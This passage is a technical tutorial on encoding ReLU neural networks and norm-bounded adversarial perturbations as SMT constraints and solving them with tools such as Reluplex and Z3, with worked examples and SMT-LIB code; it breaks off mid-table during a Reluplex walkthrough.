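# Using SMT solvers to find minimum-size adversarial perturbations for ReLU neural networks

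## What a minimum adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In the usual example, changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice can make an image classifier assign it to another class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) first reported this behaviour in image-classifying networks.

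The minimum adversarial perturbation of an input is the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. Most methods for finding adversarial perturbations follow the gradient of the network's output. They find a small change quickly but don't prove that it is the smallest. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), an exact alternative is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical constraints has a solution. It can either find an adversarial input within a given distance of the original or prove that none exists, and repeating this with different distances narrows in on the minimum. SMT solvers need far more computing time than gradient methods and work only on much smaller networks.

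### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

A feed-forward network computes in layers. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 greyscale image, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the values of a whole layer as

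V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i),

where the matrix W_i holds the weights and the vector B_i the biases. In a classifier the last layer usually takes weighted sums without a ReLU and gives one score per class, called a logit. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, but softmax preserves their order, so an analysis of the answer can stop at the scores.

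A unit is active when its input a is positive and inactive when a is negative. An active unit passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, and both operations are linear. The activation pattern records which ReLUs are active. Once it is fixed, the whole network computes a linear function of the input plus a constant. The pattern changes only where some unit's input crosses zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes one such function on each. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

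A network with one input and two ReLUs shows all of this on paper. Let its score be

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.2),

and let the class change when s ≤ 0. The score has these pieces:

- for x > 0, only the left-hand ReLU is active and s = 1 − x;
- for x between −0.2 and 0, both are inactive and s = 1;
- for x < −0.2, only the right-hand ReLU is active and s = 2 + 5x.

The class therefore changes at x = 1 and everything above it, and at x = −0.4 and everything below it.

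With n ReLUs, each in one of two states, there are at most 2^n activation patterns. The small network has three of its four possible patterns, since no x is both above 0 and below −0.2. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) draw a network with two inputs and six ReLUs that has 20 of a possible 64 regions. Hanin and Rolnick show that, when units outnumber inputs, the average number of patterns in a network with random weights grows roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For two or three inputs, that is far below 2^n. When inputs outnumber units, as they can with images, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^n, and a network with a single hidden layer and weights in general position reaches it. For 72 such ReLUs and a 784-pixel image, 2^n is about 4.7 × 10²¹. However, a search near one image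 encounters only the patterns that occur near that image, and there may be far fewer of these.

### Adversarial examples and distance

Given an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, an adversarial example is an input x close to x₀ that the network misclassifies. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, such as making the network read a handwritten 3 as an 8. A method for the targeted problem also solves the untargeted one if we run it once for each wrong class, which is nine times per image for ten digits, and keep the closest result. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) computes the exact radius around an input this way, as the smallest of the minima for the wrong classes.

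"Close" needs a measure of distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list L0, L2 and L∞ as the ones in wide use, and work with exact solvers adds L1. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Here are some changes to a 28 × 28 image, measured each way:

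| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels change by 0.5 each | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.01 each | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The single altered pixel is the smallest change under L0 and L1, and the faint change to the whole image is the smallest under L2 and L∞. The smallest perturbation is therefore defined only for a given norm. SMT work mostly uses L∞ and L1, because linear constraints can express both.

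Changing every pixel of an image slightly can change a classifier's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an L∞ perturbation of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. They explain that many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a unit has 784 incoming weights, each of size 0.5, and an attacker moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign. Each pixel adds only 0.005 to the unit's input, but together they add 3.92. With more pixels, the total would grow while the L∞ distance stayed at 0.01.

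### The minimum, and what it leaves out

The minimum adversarial perturbation problem, as Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, call it, is then:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ over all permitted inputs x, subject to the network classifying x wrongly.

For images, "permitted" means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The smallest distance is ε*. In the one-input network, with the original input at 0.1, the nearest adversarial input on the right is x = 1, at distance 0.9, and the nearest on the left is x = −0.4, at distance 0.5. So ε* = 0.5. (With a single input, L1, L2 and L∞ coincide.)

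The example treats a score of exactly zero as a change of class. *FormuEvo* (2026), which uses the targeted L1 version as a test problem for optimisation software, likewise requires only that the wrong class's score be at least equal to the right one's. If it had to be strictly higher, there would be adversarial inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary but no nearest one, so there would be no exact minimum.

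Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem in this form, with L2 distance and a target class. The exact problem was too hard for their methods, so they solved an easier one instead.

ε* is a fact about the network and a norm, and it is easy to read more into it. It does not measure whether a person would see the change. Shift a sharp-edged white stroke sideways by one pixel and some pixels go from white to black, which is an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, though the digit looks the same. Carlini and Wagner grant that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. The same number also means different things for different pictures: Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read handwritten digits without difficulty after changes of 0.25 per pixel, some thirty-five times the change that fooled GoogLeNet. And when ε* is large, the nearest "adversarial" input may really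 be a picture of something else. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make the underlying assumption explicit: the user has to pick a region in which every input deserves the same label, and no solver can check that choice.

ε* also does not give the probability that an accident will produce the change. In the unit with 784 weights, random noise of ±0.01 per pixel mostly cancels out and typically moves the unit's input by about 0.14, whereas the attacker's choice of signs moved it by 3.92. An adversarial input can be very close to x₀ and still be so rare among nearby inputs that noise would almost never produce it. This rarity hardly matters for a system facing a deliberate attacker, but it probably makes ε* too pessimistic a measure for a system facing only accidental changes, such as those from a dirty lens.

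### One example against a proof about every input

An upper bound on ε* is easy to establish, because any input that changes the class gives one, however that input was found. In the small network, x = 1 changes the class, so ε* ≤ 0.9. This bound is correct but well above the true value of 0.5, and testing x = 1 does not show that there is a closer adversarial input at −0.4.

A lower bound on ε* is a claim about every input in a ball around x₀. To show that ε* > 0.4, one must show that s is positive for all x from −0.3 to 0.5. There are infinitely many such x, so they can't be tested one by one. But s is linear on each piece, and a linear function on an interval takes its lowest value at an end of the interval, so it is enough to check the ends of each piece. The score is 0.5 at −0.3, 1 at −0.2 and at 0, and 0.5 at 0.5. These are all positive, so no input in the ball changes the class.

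Testing every possible image is impractical, even though real images have only finitely many brightness levels. If each of 784 pixels can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 images to test, about 10^374.

This difference explains why researchers wanted exact minima. A defence is a change to a network or its training that should make adversarial examples harder to find, and its proposers have usually tested it by running known attacks against it. If those attacks fail, the test gives neither an upper nor a lower bound at the radius in question. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined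 nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by depriving attacks of a usable gradient. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part, by finding adversarial inputs that earlier tests had missed.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, proposed measuring defences by ε* instead. If a defence raises ε* for a given network and input, it raises the size of the smallest perturbation with which any attack can succeed there, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. They acknowledge that the proof covers only networks small enough for a solver to handle, so for a large network with the same defence it is only encouraging evidence.

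### What a solver contributes

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether true-or-false variables can be set so that a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" is true. SMT extends this by letting the formula contain statements from a mathematical theory. Here the theory is linear arithmetic over the real numbers, so the statements are equations and inequalities such as 2x + y ≤ 3.

In the standard design that Katz and colleagues describe, a logical engine decides which statements to assume and a theory solver checks whether numbers exist that satisfy them all. Suppose the solver already knows the two places where the small network changes class, and has to decide whether

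(x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −0.4) and −0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.5

has a solution. The logical engine tries x ≥ 1, and the theory solver finds that this contradicts x ≤ 0.5. The engine turns to x ≤ −0.4, which contradicts −0.3 ≤ x. No options remain, so there is no solution, and the solver has proved again that ε* > 0.4. In practice nobody hands the solver the two thresholds; it has to work from the weights.

The theory solver uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, can also decide whether any point satisfies the constraints, and it is fast in practice. With one activation pattern fixed and an L∞ or L1 ball, searching for an adversarial input is a linear programming problem and therefore easy. The difficulty comes from the number of patterns. The general problem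 is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

A query at radius δ tests whether any adversarial input lies within distance δ of x₀. If the answer is SAT, the solver returns such an input, which gives an upper bound on ε*. If the answer is UNSAT, no such input exists, so ε* is greater than δ. Anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network on the returned input, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to test, so accepting it requires more trust in the software.

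A verifier, meaning any program that answers these queries, is sound if it never reports a ball free of adversarial inputs when the ball contains one. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete, while a gradient attack that declares the ball empty whenever it fails to find an adversarial input settles every query but is unsound. Papers define the two terms differently, particularly in how they treat false alarms, where a program reports an adversarial input that is not one. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts false alarms as a failure of completeness, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts them as a failure of soundness. A lower bound on ε* from an unsound verifier can't be trusted, and one from a sound but incomplete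 verifier may remain well below the upper bound, leaving the true minimum somewhere in between.

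## Writing the network, the class change and the distance as constraints

In a query at radius δ, the solver looks for a permitted input within distance δ of x₀ that the network misclassifies. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic accepts only linear equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", so each condition on the input must be translated into that form.

### Layers and ReLUs

The translation gives a name to every intermediate number in the network. *MUC-G4* (2025), which applies SMT solvers to compressed networks, uses one variable for each input, one for each output and two for each hidden unit, namely its value before the ReLU and its value after. Call these a and z. The weights and biases are known numbers, so each a is a weighted sum of variables from the previous layer plus a constant, which is a linear equation. The example network needs three of them:

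a₁ = x, a₂ = −x − 0.2, s = 1 − z₁ − 5z₂.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It too computes only weighted sums, so it needs no new kind of constraint.

The formula grows in step with the network. Carlini and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and a network with three layers of 24 ReLUs. Encoding it takes 784 input variables, 144 for the hidden units and 10 for the scores, linked by 82 linear equations. Nearly 19,000 of the network's roughly 20,000 weights appear in the 24 equations of the first hidden layer. This is a small problem by the standards of linear programming, but in larger networks the linear equations alone can become too large to handle. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) encodes networks that approximate the solutions of partial differential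 equations, and finds that the number of linear terms makes the exact encoding impractical for high-resolution models.

The link between a and z is the part that linear equations can't express. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes it as a disjunction, a choice between two linear cases:

(a ≤ 0 and z = 0) or (a ≥ 0 and z = a).

Both cases include z = 0, but the overlap is harmless because both give a = 0 there. The inequalities are necessary because without a ≥ 0, the second case would permit z = −3 and a = −3, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

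In this form, the solver's logical engine chooses between the two cases. Gokavarapu represents this choice with a true-or-false variable p for each ReLU. If p is true, then a ≥ 0 and z = a; if p is false, then a ≤ 0 and z = 0. The engine picks a value for p and passes the matching equation and inequality to the theory solver. Choosing a value for every p fixes an activation pattern. SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers, also has an if-then-else construct that can express the same two cases more briefly, as "z equals a if a ≥ 0, and otherwise 0". Katz and colleagues used this construct to give ReLU networks to four general-purpose SMT solvers.

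For their own solver, Reluplex, Katz and colleagues took the choice out of the logical part. They extended linear arithmetic with a predicate ReLU(a, z), which is true exactly when z = max(0, a). The network then becomes a single list of conditions that must all hold, with no "or" in it. The theory solver receives linear equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a list of the pairs that a ReLU connects. To put the equations into the form that simplex works on, Reluplex adds one variable per equation and gives it equal lower and upper bounds. For the example network these could be

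r₁ = a₁ − x, r₂ = a₂ + x, r₃ = s + z₁ + 5z₂,

and the query at radius 0.4 around x₀ = 0.1 has these bounds:

| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| a₁, a₂ | none | none |
| z₁, z₂ | 0 | none |
| s | none | 0 |
| r₁ | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| r₃ | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU pairs are (a₁, z₁) and (a₂, z₂). Simplex can satisfy every equation and bound in the table without satisfying the ReLU relation within each pair. One such solution is x = 0.1, a₁ = 0.1, z₁ = 1, a₂ = −0.3, z₂ = 0 and s = 0. Since z₁ should be 0.1, this is not yet a run of the network. Reluplex tries to repair such mismatches and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing.

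The two forms permit exactly the same inputs and outputs, so the choice between them affects the solver's speed and leaves the correct answer unchanged. (Mixed-integer programming uses a third form, with a variable that must be 0 or 1 for each ReLU. It needs finite bounds on a, which the disjunction does not.)

### Max-pooling and other functions

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values, often 2 × 2, by the largest of them. Carlini and colleagues noticed that a solver built for ReLUs can handle these too, because

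max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y.

The maximum of x and y equals ReLU(x − y) + y, because the ReLU outputs x − y when x is larger and 0 when y is larger. Finding the maximum of a window of four values takes three such steps. For example, the steps for 1, 1, 5 and 6 are max(1, 1) = 1, max(5, 6) = 6 and max(1, 6) = 6. Pooling a 24 × 24 grid in 2 × 2 windows would therefore add 432 ReLUs, six times as many as the MNIST network has in total. Carlini and colleagues did not try the encoding on a network with pooling.

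An SMT formula can also define the maximum m directly by requiring that m be at least as large as each of the four values and equal to one of them. This gives four cases, whereas three ReLUs have up to eight combinations. However, the ReLU version works in Reluplex without code changes.

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids encoding the pooling. It runs Reluplex on the fully connected layers that follow the pooling, then works backwards from the result to an image, using linear programming to undo the convolution. It can therefore handle larger image classifiers, but the radius δ now limits the change to the features that enter the fully connected layers, and the smallest such change is not the smallest change to the pixels. Some feature values also correspond to no image, so the backward step can fail, in which case the method discards the result.

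The exact approach also works for some activation functions other than ReLU. *SART* (2026) covers every activation function of the form p·a + q·|a| + r, where p, q and r are fixed. ReLU is ½a + ½|a|, and a "leaky" ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead of outputting zero is 0.505a + 0.495|a|. The S-shaped function tanh, common in older networks, cannot be written in this form, and linear arithmetic can only approximate it.

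### The change of class

A network is robust in the ball if the correct class has the highest score for every input there. A solver searches for a single input, so the formula states the negation, that for some input in the ball the correct class does not have the highest score. An UNSAT answer then proves that the network is robust in the ball. Specifications in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers also define counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

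Let y₀ to y₉ be the scores for the ten digits and suppose that the image shows a 3. The opposite of "y₃ is higher than every other score" is

y₀ ≥ y₃ or y₁ ≥ y₃ or y₂ ≥ y₃ or y₄ ≥ y₃ or … or y₉ ≥ y₃,

a disjunction of nine inequalities. One can put the whole disjunction into a single query or make a separate query of each inequality. Separate queries show how the classes differ. In one test by Xu and colleagues on an image of a 6, no other class was reachable at a feature radius of 0.2. The network could be made to answer 5 from a radius of 0.3, and 8 only from 0.5.

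Separate queries can also run at the same time. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The formula had one alternative for each of the five outputs, stating that the output's score changed by at least a given amount. Using five machines cut the time from 460 to 103 seconds in a run that ended in a proof, and from 7,548 to 785 seconds in one that found a counterexample. The speed-up can exceed five in the second case because the search can stop as soon as any machine finds a counterexample.

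A targeted query joins its inequalities with "and", whereas an untargeted query uses "or". For the network to classify the 3 as an 8, y₈ must be at least as high as all nine other scores. *FormuEvo* uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the target's score be at least as high as the correct class's, y₈ ≥ y₃. If the scores are 2.0 for 3, 2.1 for 8 and 2.6 for 5, this inequality holds but the network classifies the image as a 5. The weaker condition doesn't change the untargeted minimum, because the smallest of the nine distances is the same either way, but it can give a distance that is too small for a particular target.

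The formula must also specify whether equal scores count as a class change. If they don't, the inequality is strict and there is no nearest adversarial input. In the example network, x = −0.4 gives a score of exactly 0. With the condition s ≤ 0, the query at radius 0.5 is SAT. With s < 0, it is UNSAT at radius 0.5 but SAT at every larger radius. SMT solvers can handle both conditions, and both put the boundary at 0.5.

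Definitions in the literature do not always treat ties consistently. Katz and colleagues assign an input to a class only if that class's score is strictly the highest, so a tied input has no class. Under their definition of robustness, a ball that contains a tied input is not robust, but their formula covers only inputs with a different class and so excludes the tied one. This discrepancy affects a query only when the ball contains a tied input but no input with a different class.

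### Permitted inputs

For images, every pixel gets the constraint 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1. Without it, a solver could return an input with negative pixel values. An UNSAT answer is still valid without the constraint, because a ball that contains no adversarial input contains no adversarial image. But the computed minimum can be smaller than the true ε*.

The constraint still allows pixel values that an 8-bit image file cannot store. Such a file has 256 brightness levels, and a solver may return a pixel of 0.5371, which lies between two of them. Rounding it to the nearest level might restore the right class. An UNSAT answer still holds for 8-bit images, since it covers all real values and hence all 256 levels.

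Software often rescales the pixels before the first layer, for instance by subtracting an average brightness. Such rescaling is linear, so the formula can include it as one more equation per pixel, and δ then still measures the distance between images.

### Distance

*SART* points out that the distance constraint limits the inputs and does not change the network's encoding. The difficulty of writing this constraint depends on the norm.

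The L∞ ball is the easiest. No pixel may change by more than δ, so the formula needs only

x₀ᵢ − δ ≤ x_i ≤ x₀ᵢ + δ for each pixel i,

where x₀ᵢ is the pixel's original value. Geometrically this is a box. Simplex already keeps a lower and an upper bound for each variable, so the ball adds no equations. It also combines neatly with the pixel range. At δ = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, while a black one can only go from 0 to 0.1 and a white one from 0.9 to 1.

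For L1, the sum of the absolute changes must be at most δ, and an absolute value is not linear. Carlini and colleagues replaced it with a ReLU:

|x| = ReLU(2x) − x.

For x = 3 this is 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 + 3 = 3. On MNIST the trick adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, so the formula has 856 ReLUs, only 72 of which come from the network itself. Many of the added ones never need a case split. For example, a black pixel can only get brighter, so the change is never negative and its ReLU is always active. Even so, Carlini and colleagues report that more ReLUs slow Reluplex down, and give this as one reason their L1 experiments usually took longer than their L∞ experiments.

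Linear constraints can do the same job without any ReLUs. Introduce a variable t_i for each pixel and require

t_i ≥ x_i − x₀ᵢ, t_i ≥ −(x_i − x₀ᵢ), and t₁ + t₂ + … + t₇₈₄ ≤ δ.

Together, the two inequalities make t_i at least as large as the size of the change to pixel i. If an image lies within L1 distance δ of the original, setting each t_i equal to the size of the change satisfies all the constraints. Conversely, if an image satisfies the constraints for some values of t_i, the sizes of its changes add up to no more than the sum of the t_i, which is at most δ. The constraints therefore permit exactly the images in the L1 ball.

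Each t_i may be larger than the change in pixel i. This is harmless because a larger t_i only leaves less of δ for the other pixels. The method would fail if the distance had to be at least δ, because the solver could satisfy that constraint by increasing the t_i without changing any pixel, but finding a minimum perturbation requires only the upper limit. The encoding adds 784 variables and 1,569 inequalities. Without these variables, the same ball would require one inequality for every combination of plus and minus signs, or 2^784 in all.

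Strong and colleagues also note that linear constraints can represent L1. Reluplex accepts linear inequalities, so the 784 extra ReLUs were probably avoidable.

L2 is different, because its constraint

(x₁ − x₀₁)² + (x₂ − x₀₂)² + … ≤ δ²

multiplies variables by themselves. Linear arithmetic allows multiplication only by a known number. The L2 ball has a curved surface, and any finite set of linear inequalities describes a shape with flat faces. An exact L2 query therefore needs a solver that supports quadratic constraints. With the activation pattern fixed, the L2 problem is still convex and optimisation software can solve it efficiently, so the obstacle lies in combining the quadratic constraint with the search over patterns.

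A solver limited to linear arithmetic can still bound the L2 minimum. The L2 length of a change is at least its L∞ length and at most √n times that length, where n is the number of inputs. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so √n is 28, and an L∞ minimum of 0.05 puts the L2 minimum between 0.05 and 1.4. An L1 minimum for the same image can narrow this wide range, because the L2 minimum also lies between 1/28 of the L1 minimum and the L1 minimum.

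L0 can also be encoded in linear arithmetic, but it needs extra true-or-false variables. Each pixel gets a variable c_i, meaning "this pixel may change", and a constraint that either c_i is true or x_i = x₀ᵢ. Another constraint counts each true c_i as 1 and each false one as 0, and requires the total to be at most k. Because L0 distances are whole numbers, trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds the exact minimum. The search is difficult because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. A 784-pixel image has 784 single pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, and for each choice the solver still has to resolve the network's ReLUs.

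### The example network, solved by hand

All the pieces for the example network are now in place. Its constraints are

- a₁ = x and a₂ = −x − 0.2;
- z₁ = ReLU(a₁) and z₂ = ReLU(a₂);
- s = 1 − z₁ − 5z₂ and s ≤ 0;
- −δ ≤ x − 0.1 ≤ δ.

To find ε*, we treat δ as a variable and look for the smallest value that allows a solution. The two ReLUs give four activation patterns to try.

Suppose both ReLUs are inactive. Then the first gives x ≤ 0, and the second gives −x − 0.2 ≤ 0, or x ≥ −0.2. Both z₁ and z₂ are 0, so s = 1. This contradicts s ≤ 0, so the pattern has no solution at any δ.

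If only the first ReLU is active, then x ≥ 0, z₁ = x and z₂ = 0. The score is 1 − x, which is 0 or less when x ≥ 1. The input in this range nearest to 0.1 is x = 1, at distance 0.9.

If only the second is active, then x ≤ −0.2, z₁ = 0 and z₂ = −x − 0.2. The score is 1 − 5(−x − 0.2) = 2 + 5x, which is 0 or less when x ≤ −0.4. The nearest such input is x = −0.4, at distance 0.5.

If both ReLUs are active, the first requires x ≥ 0 and the second requires x ≤ −0.2. No input satisfies both conditions, so this pattern is infeasible regardless of the score.

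| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs with this pattern | Score | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1 | infeasible |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | 1 − x | 0.9 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ −0.2 | 2 + 5x | 0.5 |
| active | active | none | – | infeasible |

The smaller of the two distances is the minimum, so ε* = 0.5. No closer adversarial input exists, because −0.4 is the nearest solution in its own row and the other three rows contain no closer one.

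The same table can be used to answer a query at any fixed radius. At δ = 0.4, none of the patterns has a solution, so the query is UNSAT. At δ = 0.6, x may go down to −0.5, and every input from −0.5 to −0.4 satisfies the constraints. A solver may return any of these inputs, such as −0.45, which is at distance 0.55. A SAT answer therefore gives an adversarial input inside the ball, but not necessarily the closest one.

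In a larger network, each row would be a linear programming problem. Even at a million rows per second, checking every pattern of the MNIST network's 72 ReLUs would take about 150 million years, so a practical solver has to rule out many patterns at once.

### The same query in SMT-LIB

The query at radius 0.4 looks like this as input for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. SMT-LIB puts each operator before its arguments, so `(- x 0.1)` means x − 0.1, and `ite` stands for if-then-else.

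```
(set-logic QF_LRA)            ; linear arithmetic over the reals
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const a1 Real)
(declare-const a2 Real)
(declare-const z1 Real)
(declare-const z2 Real)
(declare-const s Real)

(assert (= a1 x))
(assert (= a2 (- (- x) 0.2)))
(assert (= z1 (ite (>= a1 0.0) a1 0.0)))
(assert (= z2 (ite (>= a2 0.0) a2 0.0)))
(assert (= s (- 1.0 z1 (* 5.0 z2))))

(assert (<= s 0.0))                  ; the class changes
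(assert (<= (- x 0.1) 0.4))          ; distance at most 0.4
(assert (>= (- x 0.1) (- 0.4)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns `unsat`. Replacing 0.4 with 0.6 in both places changes the result to `sat`, and adding the command `(get-model)` then prints a suitable x. SMT solvers typically compute with exact fractions, so the file can also test the boundary. At 0.5 the result is `sat`, with x = −0.4 as the only solution, and changing `(<= s 0.0)` to `(< s 0.0)` makes the result `unsat`.

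Specialised verifiers now usually take the network and the query as two files. The network is in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the query is in VNN-LIB, a language that resembles SMT-LIB. For the example, the VNN-LIB assertions would be only three inequalities: the input is at least −0.3, the input is at most 0.5, and the output is at most 0. The verifier builds the rest of the formula itself. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) defend this separation by arguing that verification then applies to the file people deploy, not to a hand-made copy. The drawback is that the meaning of a query depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute.

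A solver's result applies only to the formula it receives. If the encoding reverses an inequality or omits a bias, that formula describes a different network or question. After a SAT answer, running the real network on the returned input exposes the mistake, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to test.

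## How a solver decides whether an adversarial input exists within a given distance

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, a query is an ordinary linear programming problem. The solver's work is to choose which ReLUs to make assumptions about and to deduce as much as possible without assumptions. The query at radius 0.4 on the example network is small enough to work through in full. The solver must determine whether any x between −0.3 and 0.5 has a score s of 0 or less.

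### Boolean search with a linear solver

Most SMT solvers use a scheme called DPLL(T). DPLL is a search method for true-or-false formulas from the early 1960s, and its name comes from the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. The T stands for the theory, here linear arithmetic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as a loop:

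1. Choose a true-or-false variable that has no value yet and give it one.
2. Fill in any values that this choice forces. If the formula contains "p or q" and p is false, then q must be true.
3. Pass the matching equations and inequalities to the linear solver, which checks whether they have a common solution.
4. If they have none, go back to an earlier choice and try the alternative.

The solver returns SAT if every variable has a value and the linear constraints still have a solution, and UNSAT if no alternatives remain to try.

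In the example network, let p₁ be true when the first ReLU is active and p₂ when the second is. Suppose the solver first sets p₁ to true, so that x ≥ 0 and z₁ = x. No adversarial input in the ball satisfies this, but the linear solver can't detect that yet. No constraint links z₂ to a₂ until p₂ has a value, so x = 0.1 and z₂ = 0.2 are allowed, which gives s = −0.1. The solver therefore has to try both values of p₂. If p₂ is true, no x is possible, and if p₂ is false, the score is at least 0.5. Only then can the solver rule out p₁ being true. It then sets p₁ to false and has to try both values of p₂ again before it can return UNSAT.

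The search has visited all four activation patterns. Larger networks have the same problem, because the linear solver can set the output of each undecided ReLU almost freely, and a few such outputs are enough to push the score below zero. The solver then finds contradictions only after fixing the state of nearly every ReLU, so the number of cases approaches 2^n for n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Katz and colleagues report that this also happens in practice, and that the approach works only for very small networks.

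Early methods restricted the network or weakened the guarantee. Pulina and Tacchella (2010) replaced S-shaped activation functions with piecewise linear approximations, checked the result with existing SMT solvers, and refined the approximation whenever a counterexample did not hold for the original network. Their method could handle at most 20 hidden units. Huang and colleagues worked through the network layer by layer and replaced the ball with a finite set of points, so an UNSAT answer holds for the whole ball only if no adversarial input lies between those points. Ehlers's Planet (2017) used a SAT solver, which handles only formulas with true-or-false variables, to choose the ReLU states. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) object in *DeepCDCL* that this solver used little information about the network when choosing cases.

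### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex postpones assumptions about ReLUs for as long as it can. It is an extension of simplex, so simplex comes first.

Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, starting from 0, and a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation has one variable alone on the left, called basic, and non-basic variables on the right. The values always satisfy the equations but may violate some bounds, and simplex corrects the violations with two operations. An update changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot rearranges an equation to swap a basic variable with a non-basic one, so that the formerly basic variable can be updated.

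Simplex reports no solution when a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right side of its equation can change to bring it back within bounds. In the example network with the first ReLU active and the second inactive, the tableau reduces to s = 1 − x. The score s must fall to 0, so x must rise to 1, but x can't go above 0.5.

Reluplex also lets the ReLU pairs (a, z) temporarily violate z = ReLU(a). It first brings every variable within its bounds. Then it picks a pair that violates the equation and repairs it by setting z to ReLU(a) or a to z. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, so the process repeats. If all the bounds and all the pairs are satisfied at the same time, the current values describe a real run of the network, and the answer is SAT.

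Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are

r₁ = a₁ − x, r₂ = a₂ + x, r₃ = y − z₁ − z₂,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ must all be 0. The run goes as follows:

| Step | x | a₁ | z₁ | a₂ | z₂ | y | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
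| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | r₃ is not 0 |
| Pivot r₃ with z₁, reset r₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | z₁ differs from ReLU(a₁) |
| Raise a₁ to match z₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | r₁ is not 0 |
| Pivot r₁ with x, reset r₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | r₂ is not 0 |
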